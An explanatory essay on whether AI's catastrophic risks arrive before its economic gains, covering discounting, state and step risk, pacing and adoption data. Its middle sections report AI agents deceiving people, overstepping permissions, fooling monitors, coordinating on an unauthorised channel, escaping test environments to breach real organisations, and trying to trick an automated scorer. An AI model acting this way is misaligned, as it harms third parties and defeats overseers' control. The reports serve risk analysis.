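# When AI's catastrophic risks arrive before its economic gains

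## What is the timing argument about AI risk and growth?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise living standards faster than earlier technologies did, but some of the people who build it warn that it could also kill or disempower everyone. Economists have begun to study these prospects together, as a choice about how much danger to accept for how much growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents a simple model of that choice in which the growth and the danger arrive at once. The timing argument is that the danger may come first. A system may have dangerous abilities as soon as a laboratory finishes training it, while the economic gains come only after firms, hospitals, households and governments learn to use it, which may take years or decades.

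In this debate, "catastrophe" refers only to outcomes from which there is no recovery. Jones has human extinction in mind. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economics paper on how fast a laboratory should advance, Gan (2026) uses the word for an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

The argument has four premises:

1. Some catastrophic risk begins as soon as an AI capability exists.
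2. The growth gains from that capability begin only after it has spread through the economy.
3. Gains that come later count for less than gains that come now.
4. A catastrophe destroys the later gains along with ordinary life.

The conclusion is that speeding up AI brings the risk forward and buys a smaller return than a calculation with simultaneous gains would suggest.

Suppose that building an AI system of a given ability carries a 5% chance of catastrophe whenever a laboratory does it, and that the growth gains start 20 years later. Building it in 2030 instead of 2031 exposes everyone to that risk a year sooner, so they have a 5% chance of losing a year of ordinary life they would otherwise have had. In return, if there is no catastrophe, the gains start in 2050 instead of 2051. The expected loss from building earlier therefore comes in 2030, while the benefit comes two decades later.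 If the gains started immediately, the benefit would also come in 2030.

Hurrying can still be worthwhile if the gains are large enough or the risk is small enough; the lag only changes how large or small they must be. The argument also applies poorly to smaller disasters. A cyberattack that blacked out a country for a month might well come as soon as the capability exists, but the country would recover and most of the later gains would still arrive.

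### Existing and being in use

A capability exists when some system can perform the task, even if only a dozen people in one laboratory have access to that system. It is in use when people rely on it for real work. *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path between the two into invention, innovation and diffusion. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is an invention. A code editor that gives programmers access to such a model is an innovation. Diffusion is the spread of the technology from first availability to productive use across the economy, including the slow process of people changing their habits and organisations to suit it.

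The benefit lag, L, is the number of years between a technology's introduction and the start of its growth gains. If a laboratory finishes a system in 2030 and the system starts to speed up economic growth in 2040, L is 10, even if the laboratory sells subscriptions in between.

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems in existence, including unreleased ones. A laboratory may already be using an unreleased model to help build its successor, so the first premise refers to a capability existing rather than a product going on sale.

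### How danger adds up

The hazard rate is the chance per year (or per month) of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk, H, is the hazard rate added up over time, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Jones uses an illustrative hazard of 1% a year, which over 40 years gives H = 0.4 and a probability of about 33%. The probability is below 40% because a catastrophe can happen only once, so the hazard in year 30 applies only if none happened in the first 29 years. Gan uses a monthly hazard, and 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

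A one-time risk is a single chance of catastrophe when someone introduces a technology. Unlike a yearly hazard, it does not build up over time. If it is 5%, people face that 5% once, and those who survive face no more of it, however long they live. Jones uses a yearly hazard in one version of his model and a one-time risk in another.

A related distinction is between state risk, which builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology, and step risk, which comes from each advance to a new level, however long the advance takes. *State vs. step risk*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the terms to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It illustrates state risk with asteroids, since a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is more time. Gan treats the danger of operating a given AI model as a state risk, since each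 extra month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk.

State risk and step risk respond differently to speed. At a state hazard of 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe is about 11% over 12 months and about 21% over 24. A step risk of 5% stays at 5% whether the step takes one year or two, unless somebody uses the extra year to make the step safer. Slowing down can therefore add to state risk, so slower is not always safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when risky technology already exists.

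### Why later gains count for less

Discounting means giving less weight to welfare the further in the future it occurs. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a gain of 100 that arrives in 20 years is worth about 45 today, because 100 × e^(−0.04 × 20) ≈ 45. At 2%, the same gain is worth about 67.

Models of growth and risk use an effective discount rate, r, which allows for births and deaths. Jones starts with society's rate of impatience, subtracts the birth rate, because a growing population means more people to enjoy the future, and adds the death rate, because fewer of today's people will be there. In his main calibration, impatience minus the birth rate is 1% a year and the death rate is another 1%, so r is 2%. This rate applies to welfare. The rates that governments apply to money when they evaluate public projects usually also take into account that people in the future will probably be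 richer and so gain less from an extra dollar.

That second consideration is curvature, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. With γ = 2, the first doubling delivers half of all the extra welfare that any amount of consumption could deliver, the next doubling delivers a quarter, and so on. For any γ above 1, even infinite consumption gives finite welfare.

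Curvature bears on the lag in a way that is easy to miss. If ordinary growth of 2% a year makes people about half as rich again over 20 years, then with γ = 2 an extra dollar does less than half as much good at the end of the wait as it does at the start, before anyone applies a discount rate. An AI boom that reaches people late reaches people who need it less. (It also has more dollars to add by then, if it raises incomes in proportion, so the net loss is smaller than the fall in the value of one dollar.)

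The fourth premise further reduces the expected value of the gains. If the hazard is 1% a year throughout a 20-year wait, there is an 18% chance that the catastrophe comes before the gains. A gain that discounting has already cut from 100 to 45 is then worth about 37 in expectation. The hazard adds to the discount rate, so a 4% discount rate and a 1% hazard have the same effect as a 5% discount rate.

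A catastrophe would also take away ordinary life, and comparing that loss with growth requires a common unit. Economists use the value of a year of life, v, measured in years of average consumption. They infer it from what people will pay, or forgo in wages, to avoid small risks of death. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. A 1% chance of losing one year of life is therefore about as bad as giving up 6% of a year's consumption.

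The fourth premise is important because of the high value of life. The loss would affect everything people already have, while the gains would add to it, and the early part of the loss would come too soon for discounting to reduce it much.

### Which kind of speed

Acceleration, in this argument, means that frontier AI reaches a given level of capability sooner than it otherwise would. The opposite has recently come to be called "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

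Faster adoption brings gains forward without adding to what the most capable systems can do, as when a hospital trains its staff to use a two-year-old model or a regulator clears a backlog of applications for AI medical devices. It shortens the lag L. At a 4% discount rate, cutting L from 20 years to 10 raises the present value of a gain of 100 from 45 to 67, and the world has already run the step risk of the capability that produces the gain. Faster frontier development creates a new capability, which brings a new risk and then has its own lag before adoption.

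Policy can roughly separate the use of existing AI models from the development of stronger ones, because both draw on the same computing power. Gan divides a laboratory's compute (its chips, electricity and data centres) among serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. Under the simplest of the AI Futures Project's proposals, companies would use all of their compute to serve customers for a time. Frontier development would more or less stop, but customers could keep using existing models, perhaps with more capacity than before. A looser proposal reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for frontier development.

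Supporters of pacing often make the same distinction. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), a blog post about the letter, nearly all of the signatories want diffusion, such as better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027.

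The separation is imperfect. A company can train its next model on records of how customers use the current one, or buy back data that customers generate with it, and the AI Futures Project would forbid both for that reason. Adoption also carries danger. If operating a deployed model is a state risk, then more use over more months means more exposure, so anyone who favours rapid adoption because of the timing argument has to assume that this risk is small.

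### What is in dispute

One disagreement is about when the danger starts. If a system could escape from the laboratory that trained it, or help one employee design a pathogen, the danger starts before the first sale. If catastrophe requires people to first hand over power grids, weapons and large companies to AI, the danger depends on diffusion, as the gains do, and most of the mismatch disappears. The argument assumes only that *some* risk begins with the capability, and the size of that share matters a great deal. Out of a total risk of 5%, it might be four percentage points or half a point.

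People also disagree about how late the gains will come. At a 4% discount rate, a gain of 100 is worth 96 today if it arrives in one year and 20 if it arrives in 40, so the timing argument matters little when the lag is short. The lag L could also change over time. Very capable AI could help with its own adoption, by rewriting old software or training staff, and the lag would then shorten as the frontier advanced.

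The remaining disagreement is over values, and evidence will not settle it. People disagree about how much to discount the future and whose future counts. A high discount rate reduces the weight of both late gains and the centuries of human life that a catastrophe would cut off. An impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live, and so puts great weight on survival. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, all of whom will die without some large change in medicine.

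Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view. He accepts much of the argument that AI's dangers could arrive before its benefits. He thinks AI somewhat short of full human ability could spread the means to make new bioweapons or help trigger a major war, while medical discoveries would still have to pass through clinical trials and then reach people on a large scale. He also agrees that discounting weakens the incentive to rush. But 170,000 people die every day, and in his model a successful launch of far more capable AI would prevent most such deaths. From the person-affecting view, he therefore concludes that the early arrival of danger is a reason to keep any pause short once the dangerous capability exists, since people who wait would be living with the new threats and without the cures.

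## Does the danger begin as soon as the capability exists?

How much of the risk begins as soon as the capability exists depends on what has to spread before each kind of catastrophe becomes possible. The main routes to catastrophe are loss of control inside a laboratory, attacks on computer networks, misuse in biology, and a gradual loss of human control through wide adoption of AI.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides each path to catastrophe into a hazard, an event and a consequence. A hazard is a potential source of harm, unlike a hazard rate, which is a probability. For most AI risks, Chin treats a model's capability as the hazard. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. The hazard exists when training ends, but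 the event may also require, for example, an attacker with a laboratory and the skill to use it. Chin also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than the timing argument does, counting several million deaths even if humanity recovers.

### Loss of control inside a laboratory

This route has the fewest requirements. A company trains a system and runs copies of it on its own computers, and the copies start to act in ways that nobody authorised and the staff cannot stop. The company needs no customers for this to happen, but it must use AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools without a person directing each step) and give them access to its code and computing power. AI companies already do both.

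METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied this question in early 2026 with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission). However, the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a priority.

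The limits came mostly from missing skills. Agents finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks when the results were easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a lasting escape would require. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to seem to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken extreme measures to gain long-term power.

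METR also tested the safeguards by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes. The monitors can read a model's equivalent of those notes, because the best current models have to reason in writing to solve hard problems. METR therefore thought that current models would have great difficulty beating the monitors, but it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

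These findings support the first premise of the timing argument but do not quantify the risk. A small, though apparently not catastrophic, loss of control was possible before any sale. METR now favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over assessing each model once, at public release.

### Tests that reached real systems

About seven weeks after METR published its assessment, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation without the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the full extent of its models' hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). The evaluation included GPT-5.6 Sol, now a commercial product, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

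The core of the attack began on 8 July 2026 and peaked between 11 and 13 July, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and found evidence only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. At OpenAI's request, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research then studied about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of those agents later joined the attack.

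According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, before the breach, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

The prototype that led the effort had no users and was never going to have any, so this is a very clear case of harm that came before diffusion. But the systems the agents reached were online because companies had adopted an older technology, the internet, decades earlier. An escaped agent doesn't need anyone to give it control of something important if it can break into controls that are already online.

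Testing may also be riskier than ordinary use in one respect, because a laboratory has to let the model use a dangerous ability in order to measure it. Rules that take effect at release do little to reduce that risk. The Next Web pointed out that European reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work.

Still, the incident was far from a catastrophe. Hugging Face's security staff detected and stopped the intrusion. On METR's reading of the logs, the agents' main purpose was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, a much narrower goal than seizing power. Once an internal alert gave OpenAI's staff a lead on 19 July, they identified the agents responsible within a day, which fits METR's view that agents could not hide from an active investigation. But nobody at OpenAI had been looking in the right place during the previous week.

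OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation, a different one each time. The earliest dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All three mistakenly assumed they were still inside a simulation.

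Only the research model certainly had no customers, so these incidents are weaker evidence than OpenAI's that danger precedes release, but they do give a rough idea of frequency. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's note to clients, reports six affected runs out of 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. The risk in any single test is low, but a company that runs 141,000 tests should expect several such events, so this danger accumulates with use the way a state risk does. The count may also miss other kinds of misbehaviour, because the review looked specifically for evidence of internet access, as Chan (2026) noted in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

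### Attacks on networks

Outside the laboratory, one person with a capable model can cause an attack on a computer network, even without intending to. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a case from October 2026. A security researcher was testing ARTEX, an AI tool that searches for security flaws on its own, when it left its test environment and took customer data from WorkOS, an American technology company. The first confirmed intrusion was on 25 October, and the mass download was over by the time an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October.

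The researcher came forward, called it an accident and reported having deleted the data, which included names, contact details and parts of sales and support conversations. WorkOS and an outside forensic firm confirmed from the technical evidence that the tool was responsible. How the tool got out is still not public. The episode matters for the timing argument because it took only one user, and no hospital or factory had to change how it worked first.

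OpenAI now treats the danger as starting before release. The top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous abilities, is called Critical. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious, previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general instruction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach this level.

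On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and stated that this level calls for stronger safeguards "during development and before release". Two days later OpenAI released Astra to customers with strengthened protections against harmful use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The capability probably existed for at least 16 days before customers had the model. A few weeks are negligible beside a benefit lag of ten or twenty years, so for this route it hardly matters whether we count from the end of training or from release.

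The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested both frontier models and open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to break into. OpenAI cited the institute's results as evidence that models like GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain complex operations over long periods, and took the Hugging Face incident as a sign that these abilities carry over to the real world. Ranges measure ability on networks where nothing is at stake, so the results don't estimate how much damage an attacker would do to a defended network.

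Network attacks are the best documented of the early dangers, but they fit the strict meaning of catastrophe least well, because people can recover from a stolen database or a blackout. They matter to the timing argument mainly as a possible step towards permanent harm, for example if an escaped AI system used them to copy itself beyond anyone's reach.

### Misuse in biology

A pathogen made with AI's help could be much worse, but making one would take more than a model. Someone with the wrong intentions would have to get access by working for the developer, stealing the model, getting past the safeguards as a customer, or downloading an open-weight model. That person would then have to do the laboratory work.

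*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps with the laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, came to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols or guidance on which materials to use. A control group of 76 could search the internet, with AI models blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests.

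The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, since the ratio was 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Even at the top of that interval, only about one in six people with AI would have completed all three tasks.

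The detailed results were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

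AI helped people get started but was often unhelpful after that. In the cloning task, the models frequently produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

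So in mid-2025 the hard part of this work still depended on people's manual skill, and a model's score on a written test was a poor guide to what a beginner could do with its help. The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect, and the models it used are now more than a year old. The participants were beginners, and a trained biologist would have less to learn and might get more out of a model's advice. Biological misuse is therefore unlikely within days of a model finishing training, but it could still come long before the growth gains, because a small group can learn a set of techniques much faster than an economy can reorganise.

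### Does harm wait for deployment?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, appear to reject outright the idea that danger begins as soon as a capability exists. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between an increase in capability and its effects on society, and write that "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." They argue that people can therefore shape the effects at the point of deployment, and have less reason to worry about how quickly capabilities advance.

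"Deployment", however, can mean either that a company puts a model on sale, which OpenAI did two days after designating Astra Critical, or that firms across the economy rebuild their work around the technology. The growth gains come only after firms do that rebuilding, but someone who wants to attack a power grid needs only for the model to be sold or leaked.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point for misuse. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that their case for slow effects on jobs rests on the speed of diffusion. Their case about misuse rests instead on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. They note that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, which is the first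 premise of the timing argument as it applies to misuse.

Kapoor and Narayanan base their reassurance about misuse partly on history. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws better than any unaided person can. Defenders have gained more from these tools than attackers have, because defenders have deeper access to the systems under test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this balance broke down for a time in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

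Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of giving it goals that match its makers' intentions, and that this does not look particularly hard. They think many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The 2026 incidents count somewhat against the claim that control is easy, since two of the best-resourced laboratories lost track of what their agents were doing during tests. But inadequate monitoring is an ordinary engineering failure that a company can fix, so someone who already shared Narayanan and Kapoor's view could reasonably see what happened in July 2026 as a set of faults to repair.

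Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their economic argument and their safety argument barely overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. The timing argument assumes that economic gains are slow and that AI is hard to control. The journalist Derek Thompson holds roughly this combination of views. By their account, he agrees that AI's effects on work have so far been those of a normal technology, but he expects it to become dangerous quickly in many domains, with abilities that even its developers do not foresee.

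*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. If it is right about adoption but wrong about safety, the gap between the danger and the economic gains would be widest.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection. It argues that AI's impacts may well be gradual at first, but that this would not make AI like past technologies in the long run. Applied to timing, this objection implies that a slow start in offices and factories is weak evidence that the dangers will also start slowly, because the two depend on different things.

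### How slowly defences spread

If misuse needs only a few people with access, much of the danger depends on how prepared everyone else is when those people get it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

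The buffer closes because a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. Training the world's best model costs more every year, but matching last year's best model costs much less than it did then. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The shorter one is probably the relevant one for most purposes, because an attacker can rent a powerful server instead of waiting for a model to fit on a laptop.

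Defences take longer to put in place. Toner's examples include teaching the operators of power and water systems about AI-driven attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems that detect outbreaks early. Each needs money, staff and the agreement of many organisations, the same requirements that delay the economic gains. A hospital that takes years to adopt a diagnostic tool will probably also take years to replace its vulnerable software. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the under-defended targets that will be "at real risk".

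Suppose a capability appears at the frontier in January 2027 and in freely downloadable models that July. If a hospital chain starts work in January and needs two years to secure its systems, anyone with the downloaded model can attack the unsecured systems for 18 months. The dangerous interval is the time defenders need minus the buffer between the two releases, which is six months here.

Slow adoption of AI delays its growth gains, and slow adoption of defensive tools also leaves people exposed to its risks for longer. Speeding up the adoption of defences is a form of adaptation, which Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They argue that controlling which systems people build, and who gets them, becomes less feasible as the number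 of developers grows.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new capabilities private for a while before comparable open models appear, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. She thought it was already clear that models would soon help novices create known pathogens, and therefore that the buffer for that ability had begun. Results from Hong and colleagues suggest that this buffer had not ended by the summer of 2025. In cybersecurity, companies can give defenders a head start, as OpenAI did when it admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such programmes important but insufficient.

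Toner does not promise that adaptation will be enough. She is pessimistic if progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also excludes loss of control from her argument. People have long experience with new tools in the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer would not help with loss of control anyway, because a system that escapes from the laboratory that trained it gives the rest of the world no time to adapt between the first appearance of the capability and the danger.

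### Gradual loss of control, and how much of the risk comes early

Chin treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk from sudden loss of control. The gradual kind could happen without any escape or attack, if banks, ministries and armies hand over one decision after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Capability tests at frontier laboratories typically concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. That is understandable, because testing a model on its own cannot show how far a government will come to depend on it.

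This danger grows with adoption, as the economic gains do, so the argument that the risks arrive before the gains does not apply to it. For anyone who thinks it is the most likely catastrophe, speeding up adoption is not safer than speeding up capability development.

Sudden loss of control inside a laboratory is the clearest example of a risk that arrives before the benefits, and the outcome could be permanent. Biological misuse comes next, because people need time to gain access and skill. That delay is probably short compared with the wait for economic gains, but only the worst pathogens would threaten an irreversible loss. Cyberattacks also come early but rarely threaten that kind of loss.

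The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for recoverable dangers and thin for those the timing argument mainly depends on. The July incidents make it hard to argue that nothing dangerous happens before release, but they don't show how likely an irreversible loss of control is. METR judged in 2026 that that spring's agents were not yet capable of causing a lasting loss of control.

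## How slowly do the economic gains arrive?

Before a new capability raises living standards, a company has to build a product on it, firms have to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it, output has to rise, and households have to consume more. How long each step takes often depends little on how capable the model is.

Suppose a model learns to read X-rays better than a radiologist. Someone still has to build it into software that a hospital can use, and in most countries a regulator has to approve it. The hospital then needs a budget and a contract, and has to settle who is liable for a missed tumour. Once the software is running, radiologists finish sooner, but patients don't get operations earlier unless the hospital also has free surgeons and theatres. So managers have to change rotas and budgets before the hospital can treat more people. Even then, the hospital may spend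 the first years of savings on the system itself.

For general-purpose software, the product stage has become very short, as it was for GPT-6 Astra, and most of the lag comes later. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A model that is good enough for chat may be too unreliable for a business process, so a firm must either pay to build something better or wait for general models to improve. Managers also have to reassign tasks and retrain people, and the firm may do worse until its practices fit the technology.

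Caution also slows adoption. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption is the best policy for a technology that might cause a disaster, because others learn about the danger from each year without one. In that theory, adoption should be slower when the technology promises faster growth and the possible damage is large. If firms and governments behave this way, the danger of AI is one reason for the lag.

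### Earlier technologies

The best-known case is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in New York and London in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, when motors supplied a little over half.

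A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The first owners to switch to electricity replaced the engine with a big motor and left the shafts and belts in place, which saved some fuel and little else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But an owner whose steam plant still worked had no reason to scrap it, so the better layout spread mostly as people built new factories.

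Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. That is probably too long for AI in rich countries, because the average includes many poor countries that adopted late, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. However, Comin and Hobijn measured when a country began to use a technology, and wide use comes later.

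Computers are a closer match to AI, since they also change office work. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, roughly 15 years after the first IBM personal computer and 25 years after the first microprocessor. It slowed again about a decade later.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* why measured productivity can even fall at first. Suppose a firm where 100 people make 100 units a year moves five of them to redesigning its work around a new technology, so output falls to 95 units. Statisticians still count 100 workers but don't count the redesign as output, so measured productivity falls by 5%. When the redesign is finished, the same 100 people make 110 units. Measured productivity then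 jumps by more than the real improvement, because nobody counted the investment that produced it. They estimated that if statisticians had counted such investments in computer hardware and software, the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure.

AI may already have raised productivity in ways the statistics miss, as people sometimes argue from the J-curve. That matters less for the timing argument, which is about what people can consume. In the example, the firm's customers still go without the five units it did not make during the redesign.

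Building data centres has a similar effect. According to figures that Yu and colleagues collected, Google, Meta and Amazon planned in early 2026 to spend roughly $500 billion between them on capital equipment that year. Much of that spending counts towards gross domestic product (GDP) immediately, though households do not directly consume data centres. A rise in GDP during an investment boom is therefore weak evidence that the lag is over.

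### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses in rotation and publishes results every two weeks. Since November 2025 it has asked whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the series, puts the share at 17.3% for mid-November 2025, 21.8% for late July 2026 and 24.6% for early October. The share rose at a rate of about eight percentage points a year.

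Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until the autumn of 2025, the bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", which excluded tasks like drafting emails. About 10% of firms answered yes in late October 2025. A few weeks later, the bureau asked about AI use in any business function, and 17% answered yes. Much of the AI use that firms report is therefore for tasks other than producing what they sell.

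Another break came in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new question, which gives the old name in brackets. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in one survey, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The later figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

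Large firms are much more likely to use AI. Among those with at least 250 employees, the share using it rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, by Willison's calculation from the bureau's data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on a special supplement to the same survey, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment. But 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer functions.

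Other sources give much higher numbers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that nearly nine in ten organisations regularly use AI. The payments company Ramp found from its customers' purchases that 56.8% of them paid for AI in October 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares these sources and concludes that there is no single adoption rate. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while the typical business in the Census survey is small. Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of businesses, and a single subscription is enough for a customer to count as paying for AI.

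To gauge the benefit lag, we need to know how many firms have reorganised their work around AI, beyond just buying it. Yu and colleagues tried to measure this for the roughly 500 large companies in the S&P 500. They gave an AI model the passages about AI in each company's annual report to regulators, where false statements are illegal, and had it score the company from 1 (no mention of using AI) to 5 (AI at the core of its business). In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected it to affect their finances. Two-thirds of this group were technology companies. Almost all banks, which are among the richest and most computerised firms in the world, were still using AI only in particular products or processes.

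Small firms show a similar gap. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners who had been through its training programme for small businesses, 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who sign up for a training programme are probably keener on AI than most, so 15% may be high for small firms in general.

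### What has changed in earnings and output

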